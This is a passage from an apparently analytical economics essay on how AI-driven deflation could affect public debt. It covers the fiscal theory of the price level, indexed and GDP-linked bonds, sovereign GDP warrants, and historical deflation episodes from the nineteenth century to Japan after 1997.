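Suppose the government owes $1,000, the price level is 1, and investors expect future surpluses worth $1,000. If the price level fell to 0.8, the debt would be worth $1,250 at the original prices, but the expected surpluses would still be worth $1,000. Bondholders would feel richer, and no one would expect to pay more tax. In the theory, bondholders would then try to sell their bonds and spend the proceeds, which would push the price level back up to 1. The fall in prices would last only if people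 expected the government to increase future surpluses by $250.

Cochrane doubted that governments would do this. Voters would have to accept higher taxes or lower spending to give bondholders a windfall, probably during a slump, when governments usually borrow more. If people expect that borrowing, a long deflation should be hard to start.

A lasting change from 2 percent inflation to 2 percent deflation would require the United States to run extra surpluses with a present value of about 22 percent of GDP, equal to the gain to bondholders estimated above. If the interest rate equaled the growth rate, this would take about 0.7 percent of GDP a year for thirty years. According to the Center for American Progress, the government already needs to reduce its primary deficits by 2.6 percent of GDP, more than three times as much. Congress could find the additional money, but it has not made the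 reduction that is already needed.

Under the theory, AI could also lower prices by raising expected future surpluses. If people expected faster growth to raise surpluses by a quarter, the same $1,000 of debt would be worth $1,250, and the price level would fall to 0.8 without any new taxes. But fast growth may also raise real interest rates, which would make future surpluses worth less today. A permanent surplus of 2 percent of GDP supports debt of 100 percent of GDP when the real interest rate is 2 points above growth. If the difference widens to 2.5 points, the same surplus supports debt of only 80 percent of GDP, and prices have to rise by a quarter. Whether AI would raise or lower prices under the theory therefore depends on what happens to both interest rates and tax revenue.

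### Objections to the fiscal theory

Many economists reject the theory's account of cause and effect. Buiter (2002), in *The Fiscal Theory of the Price Level: A Critique*, argued that the theory misuses the government's budget constraint. He held that a government, like a household, must change its plans if it has promised to pay more than it will earn, whatever the price level. In his view, letting the price level adjust instead treats an obligation as optional. Cochrane replied that a government that owes its own currency has no such obligation. If prices fall, no law requires it to raise taxes, just as no law requires a company to earn more when its share price rises.

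A more practical difficulty is that the equation holds whichever side adjusts. Prices may change to match expected surpluses, or the government may change its surpluses to match the price level chosen by the central bank. Canzoneri, Cumby and Diba (2001), in *Is the Price Level Determined by the Needs of Fiscal Solvency?*, studied US data from after the Second World War and found that when the surplus rose unexpectedly, the government's debt was lower for several years afterward, as one would expect if the government used the money to pay down debt. The fiscal theory can explain the same pattern only with less natural assumptions about future surpluses. Cochrane accepted that the two accounts can fit the same data, so the dispute is largely about which assumptions seem reasonable.

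The current American budget is also hard to reconcile with the theory. CBO expects primary deficits for the next thirty years, yet investors value the debt at about 100 percent of GDP. *The U.S. Public Debt Valuation Puzzle* (Jiang, Lustig and colleagues, 2024) estimated that US debt is worth far more than the surpluses that investors could reasonably expect. Investors may be counting on a future policy change, or they may accept low returns because Treasury bonds are safe and easy to sell. If safety and ease of sale explain the gap, expected taxes are only part of what supports the debt's value.

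The theory's supporters point to the inflation of 2021 and 2022, which followed about $5 trillion of US pandemic spending with no plan to repay it. But energy prices and supply shortages also pushed up inflation in those years, so the episode does not show whether the theory is right.

Even economists who reject the theory have to accept that if prices fall permanently, either taxpayers provide larger surpluses or bondholders receive less than they expect. They disagree with its supporters about whether people's doubts about those surpluses would stop prices from falling. Under either view, a long deflation could happen if the central bank kept interest rates too high and the legislature was willing to raise taxes.

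### Countries that share a currency

Members of the euro area borrow in a currency that none of them controls. The European Central Bank (ECB) targets average inflation across the whole area, and EU treaties forbid it to buy bonds directly from governments. A member with falling prices cannot order the ECB to create money, and if its surpluses are too small, the price level does not rise to reduce the real value of its debt. Cochrane compared such a country to a company or a household that must repay its debts or default.

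Sharing a currency also removes the protection a government gets when investors expect deflation. Suppose everyone knows that prices will fall by 2 percent a year in one member country and rise by 2 percent a year in the currency area as a whole. A German or French investor who buys that country's bonds will spend the proceeds elsewhere, so still asks for about 4 percent nominal interest. The government then pays a real rate of 6.1 percent, measured in its own prices.

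Fear of default can also cause a default if it leads enough investors to sell, because interest rates then rise. *The Governance of a Fragile Eurozone* (De Grauwe, 2011) observed that Spain was paying higher interest rates than Britain despite having a lower debt ratio. Investors knew that the Bank of England could always provide pounds, while Spain could run out of euros. The ECB reduced this danger in 2012 when it announced that it would buy the bonds of members in trouble if they accepted certain conditions, and it added another program in 2022. But the ECB decides whether to use these programs, so a euro-area government facing deflation depends on a decision that the United States or Britain could make for itself.

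### Bonds linked to prices

Governments can avoid the deflation risk by selling bonds linked to a price index, such as US Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS). The Treasury adjusts the principal in line with consumer prices and pays a fixed interest rate on the adjusted amount. If prices fall, the principal and interest payments shrink, so the real cost to taxpayers stays the same.

When TIPS mature, however, the Treasury pays either the adjusted principal or the original principal, whichever is larger. If prices fell by 2 percent a year for ten years, the adjusted principal of a new $1,000 bond would drop to $817, but its owner would still receive $1,000. That payment would buy 22 percent more than the $817 the owner would receive without this floor. The floor does not apply to interest payments.

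The floor matters much less for older bonds. If past inflation has already raised the principal from $1,000 to $1,300, ten years of 2 percent deflation would lower it to $1,062. The owner would lose all but $62 of the earlier adjustment, but the principal would still be above the $1,000 floor, so the Treasury would owe nothing extra. The floor would cost the Treasury most if it sold many new TIPS shortly before prices began to fall.

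British index-linked bonds have no deflation floor, so the amount the government owes on them falls when prices fall. They made up £687 billion of British debt in June 2026, according to the DMO. If none matured, ten years of 2 percent deflation would reduce that sum to about £561 billion, compared with £837 billion if prices rose by 2 percent a year. This indexing protects the government against deflation, but it also made the bonds much more expensive for the government when inflation surged in 2022.

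### Bonds linked to growth

Price-indexed bonds do not help a government whose economy stops growing. Shiller (1993), in *Macro Markets*, proposed securities that would pay investors a share of a country's income. Kamstra and Shiller (2009) designed a version called the trill, which would pay one trillionth of US GDP each year forever. With GDP at about $32 trillion, one trill would now pay about $32 a year. The payment would rise and fall with output and prices.

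Borensztein and Mauro (2004), in *The Case for GDP-Indexed Bonds*, suggested a simpler bond whose interest rate rises when growth is above its usual rate and falls when growth is below it. Interest costs would then fall in a recession, so the government would not have to cut spending while the economy was weak. They thought investors would ask for only a small premium, because an investor who held such bonds from many countries would not lose much if one country grew slowly. *Sovereign GDP-Linked Bonds* (Benford, Ostry and Shiller, 2018) collects later designs, including one that links both interest and principal to nominal GDP.

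If AI makes output grow while prices fall, it matters a great deal whether bonds are linked to real or nominal GDP. The table shows the debt ratio after ten years for four kinds of debt, starting from 100 percent with a primary balance of zero. The fixed-rate debt pays 4 percent, and the price-indexed debt pays 2 percent above inflation, with no floor. The real-growth bond pays 4 percent plus any real growth above 2 percent, or minus any shortfall. The return on the nominal GDP bond equals nominal GDP growth. In each case, all the debt keeps the same terms for the ten years.

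| Real growth | Inflation | Fixed rate | Indexed to prices | Linked to real growth | Linked to nominal GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6% | 2% | 68% | 68% | 99% | 100% |
| 6% | −2% | 101% | 68% | 148% | 100% |
| 2% | −2% | 149% | 100% | 149% | 100% |

When growth is fast and prices are falling, the real-growth bond is by far the worst for the government. It pays 8 percent interest because output is growing quickly, while nominal GDP, from which the government collects taxes, grows by less than 4 percent. Price-indexed debt works best, because the debt shrinks with prices and the government keeps the benefits of growth.

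Linking debt to nominal GDP keeps it at 100 percent of GDP in every row of the table, although a premium of one percentage point a year would raise it to about 110 percent. Both kinds of growth-linked bond are most useful when real growth stops but inflation continues, a case the table leaves out. If this lasted ten years with inflation at 2 percent, fixed-rate debt would rise to 121 percent of GDP, while both kinds of growth-linked debt would stay at 100 percent.

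### Argentina, Greece and Ukraine

Argentina, Greece and Ukraine have issued a cruder claim on their growth, called GDP warrants, to creditors who had accepted losses on earlier bonds. The warrants pay investors when growth passes a set threshold, but they do not reduce the government's other payments when growth is slow. All three governments later tried to limit the payments or get rid of the warrants.

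Argentina defaulted on $95 billion of debt in 2001 and issued GDP-linked warrants when it restructured that debt in 2005 and 2010. In 2013 it changed the base year for its GDP statistics, and measured growth for that year was below the threshold for a payment. According to the Buenos Aires Times' *Argentina loses US$1.5-billion UK appeal over GDP linked bonds*, investors accused Argentina of making the change to avoid paying, while its lawyers called the old 1993 measure obsolete. The investors sued in London over the 2013 payment and won in the High Court of England and Wales' *Palladian Partners v Argentina* (2023).

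The dispute has continued under several Argentine governments. The investors' own *Statement from the Holders of Argentine EUR-denominated GDP Warrants* (PR Newswire, 2026) put the unpaid amount at about €1.6 billion in March, when they had just filed a new claim for 2017, 2021 and 2022.

Greece protected itself better. In its 2012 restructuring, it issued warrants with a face value of more than €62 billion, but it limited each year's payment to 1 percent of face value and kept the right to buy the warrants back. It used that right in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Greece Faces Investor Fight Over Buyback of Debt Crisis Warrants* (2025) reported that this could save hundreds of millions of euros and that the investors' trustee disputed the buyback. Proto Thema's *Legal victory for Greek debt in London* (2026) reported that a London judge upheld both the buyback and Greece's calculation of the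 price.

That price was probably 25 cents per €100 of face value, or a little over €155 million in total. Reuters' *Greek warrant holders form creditor group amid government buyback* (2025) gave it as just over 25 cents on the euro, which would come to more than €15 billion, but at 1 percent a year until 2042, the warrants could never have paid as much as 25 percent.

Ukraine's warrants carried the most risk for the government. It issued them in 2015, when a quick recovery seemed unlikely. They paid 15 percent of the value of any growth between 3 and 4 percent and 40 percent of the value of growth above 4 percent, and the total was capped only until 2025. If Ukraine had grown by 10 percent in a later year, it would have owed about 2.6 percent of GDP for that year. In an economy producing $200 billion a year, that is about $5 billion, on warrants with a face value of $2.6 billion. Growth of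 10 percent is plausible for a country rebuilding after a war, and is also the threshold for transformative growth.

Ukraine ended the arrangement in December 2025 by exchanging the warrants for ordinary bonds worth about $3.5 billion, 34 percent more than the warrants' face value, according to figures in the Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants*. *Ukraine clinches deal to restructure $2.6 billion in ‘toxic’ GDP warrants* (Strohecker, 2025) reported that interest on the new bonds would rise to 7.25 percent and that investors also received some cash. The ministry had estimated that the warrants could cost between $6 billion and $20 billion by 2041, depending on growth. In Ukrinform's *Public debt restructuring*, the finance minister, Serhii Marchenko, called them "a toxic instrument" that could have undermined the country's recovery.

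This record is strong evidence against warrants that have no limit on payments and no buyback right. It is less informative about the bonds that Shiller and the others proposed, which would also reduce payments in bad years. The Argentine dispute is the most relevant to them, because any growth-linked bond gives the government a reason to understate growth and investors a reason to suspect that it has. Linking payments to the level of nominal GDP would remove some disputes over how to separate growth from inflation, but statisticians would still revise the figures.

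A country with good credit would also have to build a market for an unfamiliar bond. According to GAO, the US Treasury considers a new kind of security only if it expects stable long-term demand, large sales and little damage to demand for its existing bonds. The Treasury last introduced a new type in 2014.

### The cost of selling growth

A government that links its debt to nominal GDP gives up the chance to outgrow that debt. In the table's example of 6 percent growth and 2 percent inflation, fixed-rate debt falls to 68 percent of GDP, while GDP-linked debt stays at 100 percent. The government gives investors a gain worth 32 percent of GDP in exchange for protection against slow growth and deflation.

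Whether this is a good bargain depends on what investors already expect. If they are more optimistic about AI than the government is, they will accept low initial payments, and the government can sell claims on its growth at a high price. If they expect ordinary growth and AI then transforms the economy, the government will have sold those claims far too cheaply. Borensztein and Mauro's argument for a small premium is also weaker here, because AI could speed up or disappoint in many countries at once, so holding bonds from all of them would not spread the risk. But workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might pay more for a bond that does well when AI does, which was close to Shiller's original purpose.

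GDP-linked debt protects the government's budget only if tax revenue keeps pace with GDP. If AI moved income from wages to more lightly taxed profits, payments to bondholders would rise with GDP while tax revenue lagged behind.

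## Falling prices and public debt in the nineteenth century

Britain after the Napoleonic Wars and the United States after the Civil War both owed large fixed sums while prices were falling. Neither country defaulted, and both eventually cut their debt ratios by more than four-fifths. The American economy also grew quickly, so the American case is the closest historical parallel to fast growth with falling prices.

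*Public Debt Through the Ages* (Eichengreen, El-Ganainy and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much primary surpluses, interest and growth in nominal GDP contributed to each reduction. The table converts the paper's percentages into points of GDP. It also divides nominal growth into real growth and price changes, assuming for simplicity that both were steady throughout.

| | Britain, 1822–1913 | United States, 1867–1913 |
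|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio at the start | 194% | 30% |
| Debt ratio at the end | 28% | 3% |
| Average price change per year | −0.1% | −0.9% |
| Average real growth per year | 1.9% | 4.2% |
| Average real interest rate | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| Average primary surplus | about 3.3% of GDP | about 0.9% of GDP |
| Effect of interest on the ratio | +305 points | +26 points |
| Effect of primary surpluses | −299 points | −41 points |
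| Effect of real growth | −155 points | −17 points |
| Effect of falling prices | +8 points | +4 points |
| Other changes | −25 points | +1 point |

Neither country's debt ratio would have fallen without the primary surpluses. American output grew more than twice as fast as British output, but real growth was still slightly below the real interest rate. With a primary balance of zero, the American ratio would have ended at about 30 percent or higher. The British ratio, also with a zero primary balance and at Britain's average real growth and interest rates, would have reached about 800 percent by 1913, assuming investors had continued to lend.

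The table probably understates the effect of falling prices in the United States, because prices there fell fastest when the debt was largest. After 1896, gold discoveries pushed prices up again, which also lowers the average.

### Britain after 1815

Britain's sharpest deflation came before 1822. The government had stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in 1797, and by 1813 commodity prices were 90 percent higher than in 1791. By 1821, when Britain returned to gold at the old rate, prices were within 10 percent of their 1791 level. They had fallen about 42 percent in eight years, or 6.6 percent a year, so a fixed payment bought about 73 percent more commodities than in 1813. The journalist William Cobbett demanded an "equitable adjustment", a cut in the interest on the debt to match the fall in prices, but Parliament refused.

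Much of the debt consisted of Consols, bonds that paid £3 a year forever on a face value of £100. Wartime investors who wanted a 5 percent return would pay only £60 for such a bond, so the government added £100 to its debt for every £60 it raised. According to *Apotheosis of the Rentier*, a history of British war finance, this cost no more in yearly interest than selling bonds at face value with a coupon of 5 or 6 percent, but it made the debt harder to refinance later. A government can replace a 5 percent bond as soon as market rates drop to 4 percent, but it gains nothing by repaying a 3 percent bond until rates drop below 3 percent. That did not happen until 1888, when George Goschen, the finance minister, told investors to accept a lower coupon or take their money back.

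Eichengreen and colleagues attributed the 25 points of other changes in the table to Goschen's conversion. That seems too much to attribute to an operation that mainly reduced interest, not the amount owed. Buying back bonds below face value also lowered the debt by more than the money spent, and the GDP figures are uncertain. *Apotheosis of the Rentier* put the peak ratio at around 260 percent in 1819, and the difference is probably partly because historians have since raised their estimates of early GDP.

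The size of the surpluses is also somewhat uncertain. Eichengreen and colleagues gave the average as 1.6 percent of GDP in their text, but their breakdown implies 3.3 percent. The higher figure must be closer, because at the average interest and growth rates, just holding the debt ratio at 194 percent required a surplus of about 3 percent.

Historians disagree about what brought the British ratio down. Needham attributed the reduction to economic growth, while Eichengreen and colleagues emphasized surpluses. The figures can support both explanations. Surpluses totaled 299 points and interest 305, so the debt in pounds changed fairly little while the economy grew. Growth lowered the ratio, but only because taxpayers were covering nearly all the interest.

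With debt at 194 percent of GDP, interest payments took about 6.6 percent of GDP a year, twice the share that the US government pays now. An income tax introduced in 1799 supplied a fifth of tax revenue by 1815, but Parliament abolished it in 1816 and did not restore it until 1842. In between, the government relied mainly on taxes on goods such as sugar, tea and beer, which took a larger share of a laborer's income than of a landowner's. The interest went to bondholders, who were well represented in Parliament, while few of the people who paid the taxes on goods could vote.

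The economist and member of Parliament David Ricardo wanted to pay off the debt within a few years through a levy on property. In *Funding System* (1820), he observed that at 5 percent interest a single payment of £20 million has the same value as £1 million a year forever. But he thought permanent taxes did extra damage, because they encouraged smuggling and tempted owners to move their capital abroad. Critics objected that landowners and merchants did not have enough cash to pay the levy. Ricardo replied that they could borrow it from the bondholders, who would be looking for somewhere to invest the money from their repaid bonds.

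If private property was worth six years of national income, the levy would have taken about a third of that property to repay the whole debt. Parliament never adopted the plan, and Britain spent the rest of the century paying interest instead.

### The United States after the Civil War

The Union government borrowed more than $2 billion during the Civil War and also printed greenbacks, paper notes that it would not exchange for gold. Prices rose by about 75 percent. Many investors had bought bonds with these cheaper dollars, and the law was unclear about whether the government had to repay the principal in gold. In the election of 1868, many Democrats wanted to repay it in greenbacks. Congress settled the question in the bondholders' favor in 1869 by promising to pay in coin. In January 1879 the Treasury began exchanging greenbacks for gold at the prewar rate.

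To make that possible, prices had to return to their prewar level, which they did in 1878 after falling about 4.2 percent a year for thirteen years. The government did not have to destroy most of the greenbacks, because the money supply grew slowly while output grew much faster, as Friedman and Schwartz showed in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963). Musk expects AI to cause deflation in the same way.

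Hall and Sargent (2020), in *Debt and Taxes in Eight U.S. Wars and Two Insurrections*, estimated that bondholders earned an average real return of 8.5 percent a year after the war, enough to double their purchasing power in less than nine years. This partly compensated them for earlier losses, since wartime inflation had covered about 12 percent of the cost of the war. They argued that until the Second World War the US government persuaded people to hold its money and bonds in wartime by promising that prices would fall afterward. Investors who believed the promise accepted lower returns during wars, and taxpayers made up the difference in peacetime.

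The tax revenue came largely from tariffs. Manufacturers wanted high tariffs to keep out foreign competitors, so Congress had a reason to keep them high even when it did not need all the revenue. By the late 1880s the Treasury had so much cash that it was buying back bonds early for more than their face value. Williamson (1974) suggested that debt repayment and tariffs helped explain why American investment rose so much after the 1850s, since bondholders who were repaid could invest the money in private business.

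Federal spending did grow in one area, veterans' pensions. In 1890 Congress extended them to Union veterans whose disabilities had nothing to do with the war. Skocpol (1992), in *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers*, found that veterans' pensions took more than a quarter of federal spending between 1880 and 1910. They also gave the Republican Party a popular use for tariff revenue. But the number of eligible veterans could only decline in the long run, and the government promised nothing similar to other citizens.

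Private debtors had no tariff revenue. A farmer who borrowed at 8 percent while prices fell by 4.2 percent a year paid a real rate of 12.7 percent. According to NBER's *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004), farmers also believed that their crop prices had fallen faster than the prices of the manufactured goods they bought. The Greenback Party campaigned for more paper money in the 1870s, and the People's Party, or Populists, demanded that the government coin unlimited silver, which would have raised prices. The Democrats adopted the silver demand in 1896 but lost the presidential election. By then the federal debt was small, but anger about deflation had come close to overturning the monetary system.

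Falling prices have seldom accompanied large reductions in public debt. Esteves and Eichengreen (2022), in *Up and Away?*, listed the thirty largest ten-year reductions since 1800 for which they had enough data. Price changes worked against the reduction in only one case, Argentina's from 1898 to 1907. They had few figures from the deflationary parts of the nineteenth century, so the list may exaggerate how rare such cases were.

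### Research on deflation and growth

The American economy grew well despite falling prices, and some writers conclude that people fear deflation too much. Cafe Hayek's *The Conventional Wisdom on Deflation Is Dubious* (2025), a letter on an economics blog, notes that US prices fell by almost 50 percent between 1865 and 1901 while industrial output grew by 5.4 percent a year. The economist George Selgin has used the same period to argue for letting prices fall when productivity rises. But one country's experience cannot show whether it would have grown faster with stable prices.

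In *Deflation and Depression*, Atkeson and Kehoe (2004) compared inflation and growth over five-year intervals in 17 countries across more than a century, a method described in the Minneapolis Fed's *Deflation*. Outside the Great Depression, they found 73 intervals with deflation, and output shrank in only eight of them. Output also shrank in 21 intervals without deflation. They concluded that the supposed link between deflation and depression comes almost entirely from the early 1930s.

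Benhabib (2006), in *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, objected that their test assumed a straight-line relationship between inflation and growth. Countries with very high inflation also tend to grow slowly, so a straight line through all the data can look flat even if deflation is harmful. When Benhabib allowed for a curve, growth increased with inflation from deflation up to moderate inflation.

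*The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015) used a larger sample of up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. The table shows its figures for average growth in output per person.

| Period | Years when prices fell | Years when prices rose |
|---|---|---|
| Gold standard, 1870–1913 | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Between the world wars, 1920–1938 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| After the Second World War, 1947–2013 | 3.2% | 2.7% |

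The difference in growth was statistically significant only in the years between the world wars. When Borio and colleagues added house and share prices for the countries that had them, long declines in consumer prices no longer had a significant link with slower growth, even between the wars. Falling asset prices did have a significant link. After a peak in either house or share prices, total growth over the next five years was about 10 percentage points lower. They found no sign that high public or private debt made falling consumer prices more harmful, but they called this test exploratory because the early debt figures were so incomplete.

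The lack of a correlation between deflation and growth under the gold standard does not prove that deflation was harmless. Suppose new inventions add 2 percentage points to growth and also lower prices, but the lower prices bankrupt debtors and reduce growth by 2 points. Growth would be the same as in other years, even though deflation had canceled the gain from the inventions. Researchers therefore have to separate price declines caused by greater supply from those caused by a shortage of money.

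In *Good versus Bad Deflation*, Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish (2004) tried to separate the effects of growing supply from those of a shortage of money in the United States, Britain and Germany in the late nineteenth century. They found that both lowered prices, but that the shortage of money had little effect on output, which they attributed to prices adjusting quickly. They therefore judged the deflation "primarily good". But when Bordo and Redish compared the United States with Canada in *Is Deflation depressing?*, they found that changes in the money supply had a larger effect on Canadian output. They concluded that a simple division into good and bad deflation did not fit the period, because both causes were at work together.

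Beckworth (2007), in *The Postbellum Deflation and its Lessons for Today*, concluded that the American deflation was largely benign. Its predictability may have helped. Bordo, Erceg and colleagues, in *Three Great American Disinflations*, compared the deflation after the Civil War with the one after the First World War and with the fight against inflation around 1980, and studied how far the credibility and openness of policy could explain their very different effects.

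This research is good evidence that output can grow while prices fall slowly, but much weaker evidence about public debt, because none of these studies measures the taxes needed to pay bondholders. The United States economy grew at a healthy rate while the country's debt became heavier in real terms, and the government needed budget surpluses to deal with that debt.

### What has changed since then

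Governments today have far more to pay for besides interest than they did in the nineteenth century. Britain had no state old-age pension until the early twentieth century, and the American government spent little on social programs apart from veterans' pensions, so their legislatures could run surpluses for decades without cutting benefits that most voters relied on. Eichengreen and colleagues, citing research on modern budgets, suggested that a primary surplus of about 2.5 percent of GDP is close to the most that governments can now sustain over long periods. Victorian Britain sustained a larger surplus for 91 years, mostly before poorer men could vote.

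Limited voting rights are only part of the explanation, since nearly all white men could vote in the United States. But American debt started at only 30 percent of GDP, so a surplus of 0.9 percent of GDP was enough to repay most of it. The US government now has debt near 100 percent of GDP and a primary deficit of 2.6 percent. It would need to improve its budget by 3.5 percent of GDP to run the same surplus, and even then the debt ratio would fall much more slowly in proportion to its size.

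Lenders in both countries knew that the government intended to return to the old gold price after the war, so they had some reason to expect prices to fall. Today's lenders expect mild inflation, so deflation caused by AI would bring them a gain that nobody had promised. A modern central bank can also create money to stop prices from falling, which a government committed to gold could not do without breaking that commitment.

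One advantage the US government has today over Victorian Britain is that most of its debt matures within ten years, so the Treasury could refinance it much sooner. Britain paid the same interest on its Consols for decades while prices changed.

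## Falling prices and public debt since 1920

Since 1920, prices have fallen for several years in a row in Britain, the United States, Japan and China, and each time public debt rose faster than GDP. None of these declines came mainly from a productivity boom, so they are better evidence of how falling prices affect public debt than of how AI would affect prices.

The table uses gross debt. Its British figures come from annual data in Crafts (2014), *Reducing High Public Debt Ratios*. Some of the Japanese and Chinese figures are rounded estimates.

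| | Britain, 1921–1933 | United States, 1929–1933 | Japan, 1997–2012 | China since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio at the start | 147% | 16% | just over 100% | 88% (2024) |
| Debt ratio at the end | 179% | 39% | about 230% | 107% (2026, projected) |
| Real growth per year | 1.9% | −7.3% | about 0.6% | about 5% |
| Price change per year | −3.3% | −7.2% | about −1% | just under −1% until early 2026 |
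| Average interest rate on the debt | 4.6% | 3.7% | fell from about 4% to 1% | 2% to 3% |
| Primary balance, share of GDP | surplus of 7% | from a surplus of 1% to a deficit of 3% | deficit of 5% to 6% | deficit of 6% to 7% |
| What ended the fall in prices | leaving gold | leaving gold | costlier imports and a weaker yen | costlier energy and electronics |

### Britain in the 1920s

Britain's national debt grew from £706 million in 1914 to £7.5 billion in 1919, according to Ellison, Sargent and Scott (2019) in *Funding the Great War and the Beginning of the End*. Prices more than doubled over the same period. The government wanted to make the pound exchangeable for gold at the prewar rate again, as it had after the Napoleonic Wars, so prices had to fall. The Bank of England raised its interest rate to 7 percent in 1920, and the government made deep spending cuts. The average price of everything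 the country produced fell by 31 percent in three years. Britain returned to gold in 1925.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2012), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study, found that between the end of the war and 1933, primary surpluses cut the debt ratio by about 7 percentage points a year, while deflation and interest added 12. The IMF's debt figures are somewhat higher than Crafts's, reaching more than 190 percent of GDP in 1933, but both series rise despite the surpluses.

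Crafts's figures imply that output rose by 13 percent between 1921 and 1924, as the country recovered from a slump, but prices fell by 24 percent, so nominal GDP shrank by 14 percent. The government ran primary surpluses of 7 to 9 percent of GDP in those years, yet the debt ratio rose from 147 to 173 percent. Holding it steady in 1922 would have taken a surplus of 27 percent of GDP.

British governments tried to balance the whole budget, including interest. A balanced budget keeps the debt constant in pounds, so the ratio of debt to GDP falls only if nominal GDP grows. Nominal GDP had grown in most of the nineteenth century, but between 1921 and 1933 it fell by 17 percent even though output rose by 25 percent. That decline alone would have raised the ratio from 147 to about 176 percent, close to the actual figure. With level prices and the same output growth, interest rates and surpluses,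 the debt equation gives a ratio of about 100 percent in 1933.

The governments that ran these surpluses answered to a mass electorate, unlike their Victorian predecessors. About 75 percent of adults could vote after 1918 and 95 percent by 1929. Spending on education, health, housing and benefits rose from 4.7 percent of GDP before the war to 8.7 percent in 1938. Crafts attributed the surpluses to a strong belief in balanced budgets and to the war, which had accustomed people to much higher taxes. A peacetime AI boom would not create that belief or accustom people to higher taxes.

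The Labour Party wanted to reduce the debt with a one-time tax on wealth, much like the one Ricardo had proposed a century earlier. A government committee estimated that the tax could raise at most £3 billion, enough to lower the debt from about 160 to 100 percent of GDP. Interest payments would have fallen by £150 million a year, but the government would have lost £90 million a year from other taxes, partly because bondholders paid income tax on their interest. Most of the committee decided that the net gain of £60 million a year, a little over 1 percent of GDP, did not justify the risk of discouraging saving.

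### The War Loan conversion of 1932

Britain's interest costs stayed high because investors had bought much of the debt during wartime inflation. The largest bond, the 5 percent War Loan of 1917, originally yielded almost 5.4 percent. Once prices began to fall, its owners earned a real return far above that. The government had the right to repay the loan at face value at any time from June 1929, but this was useless until market rates fell well below 5 percent. They could not fall that far while the Bank of England was defending the pound's gold value.

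Britain left the gold standard in September 1931 after investors rushed to sell pounds. Interest rates then fell from 5 percent in February 1932 to 2 percent in June, according to Ellison and colleagues. On June 30 Neville Chamberlain, the finance minister, offered War Loan investors a choice between repayment and a new 3.5 percent bond with no fixed repayment date. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, investors who accepted by the end of July received a bonus of £1 per £100. Chamberlain hoped to save about £30 million a year, roughly 0.7 percent of GDP. In a letter to investors, reprinted in Hansard (1959), he appealed to them to share in the country's sacrifices.

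According to The Spectator's *Important Savings* (1932), owners of only £165 million of the £2,085 million loan asked for their money back. The average interest rate on the whole debt fell from 4.5 percent in 1932 to 3.6 percent in 1934. With prices rising again after 1934 and output growing by about 3.6 percent a year, the debt ratio fell from 179 percent in 1933 to 144 percent in 1938.

The conversion was legal because the loan's terms gave Britain the right to repay it early. The US Treasury has not sold bonds with that right since the 1980s, so it lacks this protection against deflation. Investors who accepted Chamberlain's offer and kept the new bonds eventually lost a great deal to inflation. The government repaid the last of these bonds at face value in March 2015, as the UK Debt Management Office's *Redemption of 3½% War Loan* (2014) had announced.

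### The United States from 1929 to 1937

American nominal GDP fell by 45 percent between 1929 and 1933. Output and prices each fell by about a quarter, as thousands of banks failed and the money supply shrank by a third. The federal government ran a surplus in the 1930 fiscal year, and its debt in mid-1931 was about $16.8 billion, slightly less than two years earlier. The debt still rose from 16 to 22 percent of GDP over those two years because nominal GDP had fallen so far.

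Then federal tax revenue dropped by half, and the government began to run deficits of about 4 percent of GDP, including interest. Debt reached $22.5 billion in mid-1933, or 39 percent of GDP. If the government had borrowed nothing after 1929, the ratio would still have reached 30 percent, so the fall in nominal GDP explains more than half of the increase.

The gold standard limited what officials thought they could do. When Britain left it, investors began exchanging dollars for gold, and the Federal Reserve raised its main lending rate from 1.5 to 3.5 percent in October 1931 to keep gold in the country. Congress raised taxes in 1932 to reduce the deficit. Both measures probably deepened the slump.

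President Franklin Roosevelt took the dollar off gold in April 1933. Most federal bonds contained a gold clause, a promise to pay in gold dollars of a fixed weight. Congress canceled these clauses in June, in private contracts as well as government bonds. In January 1934 Roosevelt raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce. If the clauses had still been in force, the government would have owed 69 percent more dollars on each of those bonds. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had no right to break the promise in the government's own bonds, but it awarded no damages to the bondholder who had sued, because prices had fallen so much that he had lost no purchasing power.

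Jacobson, Leeper and Preston (2019), in *Recovery of 1933*, argued that leaving the gold standard allowed Roosevelt to run an "unbacked fiscal expansion". Government bonds had been claims to gold, which the government needed future taxes to obtain, but they became claims only to dollars, which it could create. Leeper (2017), in *Unbacked Fiscal Expansion*, described how such an expansion works. The government spends more, sells bonds to cover the cost, and convinces people that it will not later raise taxes or cut spending to repay the bonds. The aim is to raise prices through the mechanism in the fiscal theory of the price level.

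Roosevelt made the policy believable by separating ordinary spending, which he promised to cover with taxes, from emergency spending, which would last until prices and output recovered. The usual objection is that his deficits were too small to have had much effect. Christina Romer, for example, credited the recovery mainly to gold arriving from abroad, which increased the money supply. Jacobson and colleagues compared the deficits with the existing debt rather than GDP, which makes them look much larger. A commentary from AIER, an American research institute that favors free markets, called their account plausible but not conclusive. The monetary and fiscal explanations are hard to separate because both policies depended on leaving the gold standard and began at about the same time.

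Federal debt grew by 62 percent between 1933 and 1937, to $36.4 billion, but the debt ratio was 39 percent in both years because output grew by about 9 percent and prices rose by about 3 percent a year. Output growth was close to the 10 percent threshold for transformative growth, though much of it came from putting idle workers and factories back to work.

### Japan after 1997

Japanese share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, leaving banks with large losses, and prices in general began to fall slowly. By 2012 nominal GDP was about 8 percent lower than in 1997, although real output had grown by about 10 percent.

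The IMF found that growth and price changes together had almost no direct effect on Japan's debt ratio between 1997 and 2012. Primary deficits accounted for most of the increase. The government raised taxes in 1997 to reduce these deficits, but gave up after the Asian financial crisis and a domestic banking crisis caused a severe recession. Population aging also raised spending, and a rule meant to slow the growth of pensions did not apply while prices were falling. The ratio stopped rising only between 2002 and 2007, after the government had forced banks to deal with their bad loans and exports had recovered.

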